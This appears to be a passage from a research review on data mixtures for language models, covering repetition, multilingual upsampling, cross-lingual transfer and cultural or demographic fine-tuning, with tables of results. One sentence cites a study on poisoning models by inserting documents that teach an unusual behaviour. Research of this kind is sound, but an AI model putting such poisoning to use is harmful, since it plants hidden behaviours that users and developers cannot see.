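| 50 million tokens of German web text | About 100 training tokens per parameter | About 19 at 101 million parameters, 20 at 539 million |
| 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles | A run of about 3.74 billion tokens | About 24 at 30 million parameters, 5 at 1.17 billion |
| 100 million tokens derived from Wikipedia | An 80% target share | 48 at 35 million parameters, 24 at 80 million |
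| Code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text | More than 100 training tokens per parameter | 3 to 6, rising slightly with size |

These results agree on the direction once training length is taken into account, but not on the best number of passes. Part of the gap between 3–6 passes and about 20 may come from the size of the target sample relative to the run. In Li and colleagues' experiments, distinct target text made up 2.5% to 10% of the run, so twenty passes would have taken up at least half of it. The 50 million German tokens were only 0.5% of the smallest model's run, so an extra pass displaced little English. This can't explain the whole gap, because Li and colleagues found almost the same best number of passes across their fourfold range of sample sizes. They also increased the sample size with the model size, which a developer with a fixed number of volunteers can't do.

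The type of text mattered more. Mathematics did best with five or six passes, while medical text and Wikipedia did best with three or four. In general, text that the model could predict more easily tolerated more repetition. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) earlier in the run made overfitting start after fewer passes.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of distinct examples directly, by holding the share fixed and replacing distinct text with repeats. Four passes over a quarter of the mathematical text worked nearly as well as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply beyond two passes. Repeats may have been a poor substitute there because an encyclopedia contains many separate facts that a model can't work out from other articles.

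### From predicting text to behaving differently

Share, number and repetition also have different effects in fine-tuning. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023) kept the amount of specialised data fixed and varied the amount of general conversation mixed with it. Mathematical ability hardly changed, which is evidence that the number of specialised examples matters more than their share. But coding ability did change, and the paper suggests that share matters more when the two sources resemble each other.

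A 2025 study by the UK's AI Security Institute also found that the number of inserted documents, not their share of the training data, determined whether models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned an unusual behaviour.

The share of target examples matters when other examples conflict with them. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), very small models learned a rule from examples. When every example followed the rule, the models beat chance after four passes over 400 examples (1,600 exposures) or ten passes over 200 (2,000 exposures), so repetition could replace half of the distinct examples. But accuracy fell gradually as the proportion of exceptions rose, with no threshold.

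These results suggest that share matters when the model is short of capacity, or when the two sources give different answers to the same kind of prompt. A reward model that pools opposing verdicts follows their shares exactly, and adding generic answers to the economics data weakened its political effect even though the number of economics answers and training passes stayed the same. When the sources don't compete, the number of target examples and how often they are repeated seem to matter more. Generic data can even help, as it did when matching examples taught models what the name Michael meant.

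German and English web text interfere very little with each other in training, because a few words are enough to predict which language comes next. The Apple experiments therefore show that a model can still learn from a small German sample mixed with a great deal of English. They don't show that it would still learn from 5,000 formal conversations mixed with ten million chatty ones in the same language.

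Loss on target text is also a poor measure of behaviours that depend on a few words. Suppose a formal reply of 100 tokens contains one pronoun that marks it as formal, and training raises the model's probability of choosing that pronoun from 20% to 80%. The loss on that token falls by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 nats, but the average over the reply falls by only 0.014. Zhou and colleagues saw the loss vary by up to 0.0085 between runs that differed only in random seed. A large change in how the assistant addresses people would therefore barely stand out from the noise, while better prediction of medical or legal vocabulary could lower the loss much further without affecting how it addresses them.

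Sedova and colleagues measured loss and also tested their models on seven German benchmarks translated from other languages. Increasing the distinct German text from 50 million to 1 billion tokens raised the 539-million-parameter model's average score from 38.8% to 42.6%. The 101-million-parameter model scored 38.6% with the full billion, so the larger model's size and far greater amount of English training text made up for having one-twentieth of the German text. These benchmarks test reasoning, science and language skills, and the models scored close to chance on some of them. The best number of passes over the German text for learning to predict German may not be the best number for learning how German speakers want an assistant to treat them.

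## What sampling low-resource languages more often gains and costs

Developers of multilingual models have worked on this problem longer than anyone else. mC4, a widely used collection of web pages, has about 92,000 times as much English text as Yoruba text, so training on the pages in their natural proportions would include almost no Yoruba. Since the late 2010s, developers have sampled such low-resource languages more often and measured the effect on both low-resource and high-resource languages.

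Languages are also a favourable case for the small source, because the language of a question indicates which data applies. If upsampling failed here, it would be unlikely to work when two groups want different answers to the same question in the same language.

### Temperature sampling and the cap on repeats

Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, trained one model to translate between English and 102 other languages. The language with the most data had almost 2 billion sentence pairs, and the one with the least had tens of thousands. They put a marker before each sentence to show the model which language to translate into.

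They chose how often to draw each language by temperature sampling. If language l supplies a fraction p_l of the data, the probability of drawing an example from it is

q_l = p_l^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all languages),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1, every language keeps its natural share. As T rises, the shares become more equal.

Suppose one language supplies 1% of the text and another 99%. At T = 1.43, the two terms are 0.01^0.7 = 0.04 and 0.99^0.7 = 0.99, so the small language's share rises to about 4%. At T = 3.33, its share is about 20%. Well-known multilingual models have used both settings. The result also depends on how the rest of the data is divided. If eleven other languages supply 9% each, T = 3.33 raises the small language's share to only 4.5%.

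The table gives the 2019 model's scores for translation from English, on a scale where higher is better.

| Training | 25 largest languages | 25 smallest languages |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each language | 29.34 | 11.72 |
| Shared model, T = 1 | 28.63 | 6.24 |
| Shared model, T = 5 | 28.03 | 12.75 |
| Shared model, T = 100 | 27.20 | 12.87 |

Assuming a model with no data in a language would score about zero, the degree of tracking for the smallest languages was 0.53 at T = 1 and 1.09 at T = 5. Upsampling therefore roughly doubled their scores and raised them above what a model could reach with only their own data, while the largest languages lost 0.6 points.

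Sampling a low-resource language more often means repeating its text more. In a run as long as the whole dataset, raising a language from 1% to 20% means twenty passes over its text. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) calculated that at T = 3.33, a run of a trillion tokens repeats the smallest languages in mC4 more than 100 times. Of the three model sizes trained at this temperature, the largest clearly overfitted to Yoruba, while the smallest did so only in a longer run. In the later German-English experiments, too many passes also raised the loss.

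Their remedy, UniMax, divides the training budget as evenly as it can while capping the number of passes over any language's data. It starts with the smallest language, which gets an equal share of the budget or as much as the cap allows, whichever is less. The rest is divided among the other languages in the same way. For example, suppose the budget is 100 billion tokens, the cap is five passes, and three languages have 2, 10 and 500 billion tokens. An equal share would be about 33 billion, but the smallest language can use only 10 billion, so the other two get 45 billion each. With a cap of one pass, the split would be 2, 10 and 88 billion.

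On TyDi QA, a test with questions written by native speakers, UniMax beat both T = 1 and T = 3.33 on average at all three model sizes. It beat T = 3.33 even in Swahili, despite using less Swahili text. English made up 47.7% of pretraining at T = 1 and about 1% under UniMax, but its score differed by only about 1%. Before the test, the models were trained further on questions and answers in each language, which may have hidden some of the effect of pretraining.

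Other work on translation also favours less oversampling of low-resource languages. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) found that in larger models, sampling temperatures of 1 or 2 were often better than the usual 5 for both high- and low-resource languages.

Upsampling also repeats any flaws in the data. Chung and colleagues cite an audit in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), going from 25 to 400 languages under temperature sampling raised the loss by up to about 0.1. The paper attributes much of the harm to noisy text in very small languages rather than to the number of languages.

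### Why two teams chose differently

Two teams tested upsampling in 2025 and made opposite decisions. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 languages, with a focus on Russian. Its developers first compared sampling methods by training on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table shows perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), so lower is better. The last column is labelled with the language code for Telugu.

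| Sampling | English | Russian | Arabic | Bulgarian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| T = 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| T = 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, up to six passes | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.15 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

The developers kept the natural shares because they cared more about the high-resource languages. They describe the damage to those languages as substantial, which is fair for T = 3.33 but too strong for T = 1.43. The milder setting raised English loss by 0.013 nats and lowered Telugu loss by 0.084. Someone who cared equally about every language in the test would have chosen to upsample. UniMax made English worse in this test without helping Telugu, and it is unclear why.

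In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) had the opposite priority. They built a speech-recognition system at Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages, and their stated goal was to support low-resource languages as well as possible while limiting the harm to other languages. They upsampled both small collections of recordings and languages with little data. The table gives the percentage of characters the test models got wrong, first by how much data a language has and then for two of the collections.

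| Sampling | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | MLS recordings | Common Voice recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upsampling | 6.75 | 8.09 | 26.40 | 3.20 | 21.30 |
| Intermediate | 6.54 | 7.86 | 23.09 | 3.32 | 16.42 |
| Uniform | 6.28 | 6.12 | 21.14 | 3.86 | 17.73 |

Of the seven settings tested, uniform sampling was the best for low-resource languages and no upsampling was the worst. Uniform sampling also had the lowest error for high-resource languages, but errors rose by a fifth on MLS, a collection in languages that already had plenty of data.

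The final system used the intermediate setting, which kept about 63% of the improvement for low-resource languages. Uniform sampling gave more weight to a collection that covers more than 1,000 languages but only a narrow range of audio. Keren and colleagues worried that relying too heavily on that collection would make the system worse at noisy, varied speech.

In both sets of measurements, sampling languages more evenly helped small languages and hurt some of the largest, so the results don't conflict much. The teams mainly differed in whom they were building for. Gamayun's developers chose their languages partly for business reasons and judged the model mostly on English and Russian. Slightly worse results on a few large languages mattered little to Meta's team compared with gains across hundreds of small ones. Speech recognition is also easier than writing text, because the recording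 largely determines the right answer.

Adding new data helped more than any sampling rule. For 13 languages that existing collections already covered, newly collected recordings cut the error from 39.46% to 11.50%. This overstates the benefit because the test recordings came from the same collection effort as the new data, but upsampling gained only about five points for low-resource languages.

### How languages help and hinder each other

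Giving one language a larger share takes training away from the others, but text in one language can also teach a model something about another. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied both effects in 774 training runs. To measure transfer, they trained one model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens. They then counted how many tokens a model trained on an even mix of two languages needed to reach the same loss:

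transfer score = 2 − (tokens the mixed model needs) / 42 billion.

A mixed model that needs 84 billion tokens has been trained on 42 billion in the target language, so its score is 0, as we would expect if only the number of target tokens mattered. The score is positive if the second language replaced some of the target data and negative if it made the model need more target data.

Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training signals. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. But the average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted the effect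 in the other direction.

Transfer also depends on the language the model has to write. When Arivazhagan and colleagues trained a model only to translate into English, it scored 30.56 on the 25 smallest languages, compared with 21.63 for separate models. A model trained only to translate out of English gained about one point. Every language's examples helped teach the first model to write English. Sources seem to help each other most when they require the same kind of output.

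Adding languages to a model usually makes it worse at the ones it already has, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Gamayun's developers saw it when they trained two models on the same amount of English and gave one of them three other languages as well. The multilingual model predicted English less well. Longpre and colleagues describe the effect with

L = L_∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β,

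where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D_t the number of training tokens in the target language. L_∞ is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, and the other letters are fitted constants. They estimated φ at 0.11, so more languages need a larger model, and ψ at −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own.

Under this law, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without making any of them worse needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Each language then gets 32% less data. The compute required rises by a factor of about 3.84, only 4% less than training four separate models with a quarter of the languages each. The calculation assumes equal shares and ignores repetition, so it is optimistic for languages with little text.

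*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* proposed that the loss on a language family depends only on that family's own share of the data. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models, each trained on 50% Chinese text. The rest was 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese for one model, and the reverse for the other. The model with more Japanese was much better at predicting Chinese, although Japanese belongs to a different family. Chinese and Japanese share many written words.

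Cao and colleagues replace a language's share with an effective share, which is the sum of all the languages' shares, each weighted by how much that language helps. They estimate the weights with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much a player adds to every possible team. If Japanese text helped 0.3 times as much as Chinese text in predicting Chinese, a mix with 5% Chinese and 50% Japanese would have an effective Chinese share of 20%.

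They used their law to find the mix with the lowest average loss over ten languages. This mix beat equal shares by 0.033 nats per language, but it cut French, Spanish and Malay to 1.5% each. A second search, for the best average score on a commonsense test in five languages, produced a mix of 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and 0.1% each of French, German and Spanish. A developer who optimised for this test would therefore give German speakers a model trained on almost no German. The resulting model answered 35.6% of questions correctly, compared with 34.3% for equal shares.

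The other study suggests that much of the competition comes from limited capacity. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models with layers that each contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts, and use only one of them for each token. Adding experts lets a model store more without much extra computation per token. Going from 12 to 200 languages, with the same amount of training text per language, raised the loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.014 in one with 32 experts. The increase was therefore 83% smaller with 32 experts, though one of three repeats with different random seeds gave 66%.

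Extra capacity doesn't protect every language equally. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages, 1.92 times the original computation restored the average loss on the first 50, but 32 of them still had worse results than before. A configuration that protected all 50 used 2.32 times the computation.

### Speaking a language without sharing its speakers' views

A small share of the training data is therefore a manageable problem for competence in a language. Moderate upsampling helps, related languages can supply part of what is missing, and larger models lose less from sharing their capacity across languages. This is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments in which a few dozen non-English examples improved replies in many languages.

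These experiments score a model on predicting, translating or transcribing text, so they don't test whose values it expresses in the language. The accuracy of a transcript, for example, doesn't depend on what the speaker believes. The prompt's language is a strong cue to which words the model should use, but a weaker cue to which opinions it should express. A model can write good Swahili while giving advice on family obligations that it learned from English web pages.

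If English text makes a model better at Swahili, the model is drawing on the generic source when it writes Swahili. This transfer improves its grammar and general knowledge, but it may also carry over values and assumptions that Swahili speakers don't share. The low-resource languages that depend most on transfer could be the most affected.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared answers from Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. More capable models gave answers in Portuguese that were closer to those of the surveyed population, but the pattern was inconsistent in some other languages.

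## Whether a culture's data makes a model behave like that culture

A model could correctly state what guests bring to a Nigerian wedding, predict how Nigerians would answer an opinion poll, or give a Nigerian user the advice a Nigerian friend would give. Training data from a culture can improve one of these abilities without improving the others. Established tests exist for cultural knowledge and survey answers, but fewer exist for open conversation, which is usually what developers care about.

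### How researchers measure cultural fit

Studies often use two tests of everyday cultural knowledge, BLEnD and NormAd. BLEnD contains questions about daily life in 16 countries and regions. Each NormAd item is a short story, such as one in which Emily takes pastries to a friend's house in Zimbabwe, with a question about whether the character's behaviour was socially acceptable in that country.

For values, researchers mostly use the World Values Survey, whose latest wave questioned 93,728 people in 64 countries. They describe a person to the model, such as a Slovak woman over 65 with a degree, and ask it to answer a survey question as that person. Such a description is called a persona. After many repetitions, they compare the spread of the model's answers with that of real people, often using the Wasserstein distance. For a question with answers from 1 to 10, this is

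distance = (1/9) × the sum of |P(k) − M(k)| for k = 1 to 9,

where P(k) is the fraction of people who answered k or lower and M(k) is the same fraction for the model. The distance is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they sit at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 and the other half answer 10. A model that always answers 5 nearly matches their average of 5.5, but its distance is 0.5 because nobody holds that view.

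Other studies compare each of the model's answers with one real person's answer, which can give a less realistic model a higher score. If 70% of a group says yes, a model that always says yes matches a random member 70% of the time. A model that randomly says yes 70% of the time matches only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, although it reproduces the group's split exactly.

Models also tend to answer survey questions neutrally or cautiously. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore turns the questions into dilemmas, for example by replacing a question about the importance of religion with a decision about workplace policy.

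### How much cultural content each training stage contains

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million documents and prompts from public datasets. They counted any cultural content, from moral attitudes to a sum in rupees.

| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX, web pages in 80 languages | 65.0% |
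| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct, used for Olmo 3 | 12.1% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Training on reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The share of data with cultural content falls sharply after pretraining, though not at every step. Cultural content appeared in 23.9% of real users' conversations with AI models, about twice the share in the fine-tuning data.

Part of the fall comes from a change of subject, since mathematics supplied 42% of the labelled fine-tuning prompts. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88% of web pages to 49% of fine-tuning prompts and 36% of preference prompts. The comparison probably exaggerates the fall, because the researchers labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long page has more chances to mention something cultural. They also sampled most languages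 equally, which gives small languages more weight than they have in the full collection. Human annotators often disagreed about the labels.

Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered but eventually stopped raising the share of cultural content. The cultural content in some languages is also disproportionately about one country. Among Spanish pages with cultural content and an identifiable location, 31.5% concerned Spain and 13.5% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Mexicans who write to a model in Spanish are therefore using a language that the data links more often to Spain than to Mexico.

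### Training on the cultural examples, or labelling them

Sahu and colleagues tested two ways of giving the cultural examples in a training mix more influence. Both tests used versions of Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, and a fine-tuning set made by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages. They didn't remove the cultural examples from the mix, so their experiments can't show what a model loses without them.

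In one experiment, a version that had already been fine-tuned was trained further on only the 15% of prompts with cultural content. Its NormAd score rose by just 0.2 points, while its scores on BLEnD and school mathematics fell by 0.8 and 5 points. The table shows the percentage of BLEnD questions the model answered correctly for some of the countries.

| Country | English prompts, before | English prompts, after | Local-language prompts, before | Local-language prompts, after |
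|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.8 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| China | 42.7 | 41.9 | 49.9 | 45.9 |
| Mexico | 41.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 | 39.1 |
| Algeria | 41.0 | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Nigeria | 22.9 | 20.1 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| Ethiopia | 31.3 | 27.8 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| All 16 countries and regions | 38.6 | 38.5 | 32.8 | 32.0 |

The United States had the highest score before the extra training and still gained from it. Before the extra training, using the local language helped for China and Mexico but hurt badly for Algeria, Nigeria and Ethiopia. The model could give some facts about Ethiopia in English but not in the local language.

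This is weak evidence that cultural data in general is ineffective. Translating an English prompt into Amharic adds Amharic text but no information about Ethiopia. Sahu and colleagues note that other teams had more success with data collected for its cultural content.

The other experiment kept the whole fine-tuning set and added labels for each example's subject, task, language, location and type of cultural content. The labels came between the prompt and the reply, with some left out at random, so the model learned to write labels before answering. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised the NormAd score from 65.4 to 73.4 and the score on a test of social bias from 41.3 to 47.3. The BLEnD score fell by a point.

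The training examples were the same in both runs, so the gain fits the view that a model can learn several behaviours and needs a cue to determine which one it follows. But the gain depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When they told the models to reason step by step first, the labelled model scored lower on NormAd than the unlabelled one (64.7 against 68.6). The researchers also added all the labels at once, so the cultural ones may not have caused the improvement.

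### Retraining a model for its five worst-served groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used real survey answers as target data. They built 63 personas from combinations of country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education, and asked models how important God was in each persona's life, from 1 to 10. A model's country of origin poorly predicted how well its answers fit that country's survey data. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an average distance of 0.436 from the survey data for Chinese personas, the worst result of any of the three models in any country.

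The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on the five personas each had imitated least accurately. These were all American for Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3. Each model trained on 1,000 to 1,200 survey questions unrelated to religion, with the most common answer in the persona's group as the correct reply. The researchers then asked each model about God again, using all 63 personas. Negative figures in the table mean the model's answers moved closer to real people's.

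| Personas | Bielik, trained on Americans' answers | Qwen3, trained on Chinese people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five targeted | −16.8% (5 of 5 improved) | +13.9% (4 of 5 worsened) |
| Other Americans | +6.3% (6 of 12 improved) | −13.5% (15 of 17 improved) |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% (3 of 23 improved) | +27.6% (2 of 18 improved) |
| Slovaks | −10.4% (20 of 23 improved) | +1.6% (9 of 23 improved) |

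Bielik's average distance for its five targets fell from 0.342 to 0.284. Of the other 58 personas, 29 improved and 29 got worse, so the average hardly changed. But the five worst-served personas were now all Chinese people over 50, and the worst of them had a distance of 0.439, whereas the worst American persona had started at 0.365.

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved Bielik's answers up the scale for everyone. This brought them closer to the answers of Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious on average, but further from those of Chinese people, 52% of whom chose the lowest answer. Naming the country in the prompt didn't confine the change to Americans.

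It is less clear that Bielik learned anything about American culture. Qwen3 was trained on Chinese people's answers, yet for the persona it matched worst, its answers also moved up the scale, away from the Chinese population's. If the format of the training questions taught both models to choose higher numbers, that could explain much of both results. Training a comparison model on shuffled answers would have tested this. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's earlier preference tuning made it avoid dismissive answers about God, but they didn't test this.

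Neither run included generic data or answers from the other countries. Adding correct answers for Chinese and Slovak personas might have taught Bielik to limit the change to American personas, as the matching examples did in the bird-name experiment.

### Survey answers, encyclopedia articles and described norms

Survey answers give a model little detail about how people act on their values. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared survey answers with Wikipedia articles about each culture and with NormAd's descriptions of social rules and short stories applying them. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten settings. A setting paired a language with one or two countries, such as Arabic with Iraq and Jordan.

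The test was to label 68,607 texts as offensive or not by the standards of the relevant culture. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey answers | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| Described norms | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
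| Survey answers and norms | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Training on survey answers alone didn't improve any of the models. Training on survey answers and norms together produced the best result for Llama, but none of the training data improved Gemma or Qwen. Some of Llama's gain had little to do with culture, because the combined training also reduced its share of unusable answers from 21% to 9%.

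Adilazuarda and colleagues also measured whether each adapter suited its own culture. They divided its score on its own culture's test by the best score any adapter achieved there, then averaged the results. With survey data, Llama averaged 0.76. Its adapter trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico was the best of the ten in eight settings, including Arabic, Bengali and German. Adding norms raised Llama's average to 0.89 and the other two models' averages by 0.02 each. Adding Wikipedia as well lowered the average for all three models.

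Ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1 on this measure, so a high score can mean either that the adapters are well matched to their cultures or that training barely changed them. Even with survey answers and norms together, only one of Llama's ten adapters was the best on its own culture's test.

The study gives some support for describing behaviour in concrete situations instead of relying on survey answers. But recognising offensive text is a classification task, so the results provide little evidence of how a model would treat a user from that culture.

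### A better average match with less variety

The main objection to cultural fine-tuning is that a model can match a population better on average by ignoring the people who disagree with the majority. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models then answered the same 31 questions on behalf of 80 other people per country. Each prompt gave the person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

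The models' answers became more similar to those of the individuals they stood for, with gains of 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The variety of their answers collapsed:

| Measure | Real people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers for people from different countries, out of 100 | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| Different answers used per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
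| Answers that match the most common human choice | 50% | 39% to 42% | 48% to 58% |

After training, Gemma 2 gave nearly everyone the same answer to each question, even though every prompt named the person's country.

A model that uses little more than one answer per question can't reproduce disagreement within a country, though the first measure doesn't directly show this loss of variety because it compares people from different countries. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Models playing members of these communities varied less across demographic profiles than the real subgroups did. They matched people under 45 better than older people, and usually came closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants personally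 valued.

Some of the flattening that Zhang and colleagues measured may come from the test. Their main score compares the model with one person at a time, which favours majority answers. The models also always gave their most likely answer. If 55% of Nigerians and 60% of Russians choose the same option, a model that had learned both figures exactly would still choose that option for every Nigerian and every Russian. Sampling its answers would restore some of the variety. However, the untrained models also always gave their most likely answer, and their answers varied more.

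The preference for majority answers doesn't explain every case. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "not very much". Zhang and colleagues see this as a safe choice near the middle of the scale. Under their scoring rule, which gives partial credit for nearby answers, "somewhat" would have scored higher.

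The evidence about minorities is mixed. For the worst-matched group of Nigerians, training on all 14 countries improved the match in three models and worsened it in the other three, by as much as 27% in Qwen2.5. When the researchers left out the American and Australian examples, all six models matched this group worse than before any training. The number of Nigerian examples stayed the same and their share of the training data rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, so a larger share didn't prevent the worse match. An average over the population would have hidden this result, though it comes from only one small group in one country.

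Zhang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can change a model only within a narrow range of its internal activity, so the model learns the strongest patterns in the data and loses rarer views. To look for this limit, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in the original model's pool were still in the pool after fine-tuning. The newly active neurons usually numbered less than half of the original pool.

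These measurements fit the explanation, but the researchers say they aren't a causal test. A model that has learned to give everyone the same answer might use fewer neurons as a result. A more informative test would compare models with deliberately wider and narrower limits on what training can change.

Separate adapters, like those in the ten-setting study, could stop one culture's answers from overwriting another's, but they wouldn't preserve disagreement within a culture if the training data had already removed it. Czolgowski and Iyasele's data had removed it by including only the most common answer from each group. Training on individual answers and sampling from the resulting model would be a fairer test of whether losing that disagreement is unavoidable.

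### From recognising a norm to acting on it

Models often know more about a culture than their replies show. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how well models matched documented behaviour when they chose from a list and when they wrote freely. The gap in favour of English-speaking countries was much larger in free writing:

| Gap in favour of English-speaking countries, in percentage points | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
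|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | 7.9 | −1.4 | 11.2 |
| Writing freely | 21.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Writing freely, with a relevant value stated | 20.0 | 21.8 | 20.4 |

Naming the country as well as the value cut the gap to between 5.8 and 7.3 points. Much of the cultural knowledge was therefore already in the models, but they didn't use it by default. More target data might do little here if it only repeats facts the models have already learned.

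Predicting a culture's survey answers accurately isn't enough to make a model behave like that culture, because people's survey answers are a poor guide to what they would do. Yao and colleagues gave participants a standard values questionnaire, then asked them to rank the values that mattered in specific situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would put first only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The order also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than independence in questions of law and rights, but gave independence about three times as much weight as conformity in personal life choices. A model could reproduce every questionnaire answer and still give advice that these people would reject. This may be one reason training on survey answers changed behaviour so unevenly in the study by Nie and colleagues.

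Collecting preferences between replies has a different weakness. Yao and colleagues examined how PRISM participants explained their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Participants mentioned agreement with the reply's values in only 11.4% of explanations, and helpfulness in 55.7%. Even for the pairs of replies whose values differed most, they mentioned values in only 10.4% of explanations. A developer who gathers such comparisons from a target culture may therefore learn mostly which replies people there find useful, and much less about the values they want the assistant to follow.

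## Which demographic groups gain when their data is added

Training a model on a group's data can improve its fit to that group, to everyone, or to other groups more than to the group itself. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to measure the model's fit to that group and to others before and after training. Several studies have done this for ethnicity, sex, politics, education and income, mostly in the United States.

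### Thirty people's answers to a robbery game

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, used an experiment in which 929 US adults played robbers choosing between two beaches. A queen announced, perhaps falsely, that she had added security. Participants estimated the chances that the security was at the first beach, the second or both, then robbed one beach or gave up. The researchers had GPT-4.1 play the game as each participant, using that person's demographic details.

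They also fine-tuned six copies of GPT-4.1 on a quarter of the participants from one, four or all eight versions of the game. The smallest samples contained about 30 people. For three copies, they chose participants at random. For the other three, they drew participants from each ethnic group in turn to make the groups as equal as the data allowed.

To compare the model's estimates with people's, they used the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the spread of people's answers, M the spread of the model's and A the average of the two,

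distance = √(½ KL(P, A) + ½ KL(M, A)),

where KL(P, A) is the sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / A(x)) over all answers x. The distance is 0 for identical spreads and 1 for spreads with no answer in common. If people split evenly between two answers and the model always gives one of them, the distance is 0.56. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores how far apart the answers are.

Fine-tuning cut the distance by at least half in all six copies. The fit improved for every ethnic group but remained best for White participants, even when the training sample was balanced. Wang and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that language models most resemble people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They suggest that models may learn how outsiders describe a group instead of how its members behave, and that matching each group's beliefs may require more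 than a balanced sample.

Most of the improvement probably had little to do with ethnicity. The original GPT-4.1 gave only 19 different combinations of estimates, compared with 340 from people and 244 to 374 from the fine-tuned copies. Removing the demographic details from one copy's training data hardly changed its distance from any ethnic group. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned from the sample how varied people's answers are in general, which would improve its match to every group.

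The advantage for White participants may also partly reflect group size. A small group's answers are a noisy sample, so even a perfect model will seem further from them than from a large group's. With ten equally common answers, and as many simulated people as real ones, a perfect model would be a distance of about 0.3 from a group of 30 people and 0.07 from a group of 600.

Fine-tuning also made the model's choices fit its beliefs better. The original GPT-4.1 almost always robbed the beach it considered most likely to be guarded. People made that choice 24.7% of the time, and the copies trained on all eight versions made it 23.8% and 24.4% of the time. But the best copy reproduced only 10 of the 13 statistically significant relationships in the human data, and it produced three that weren't in that data.

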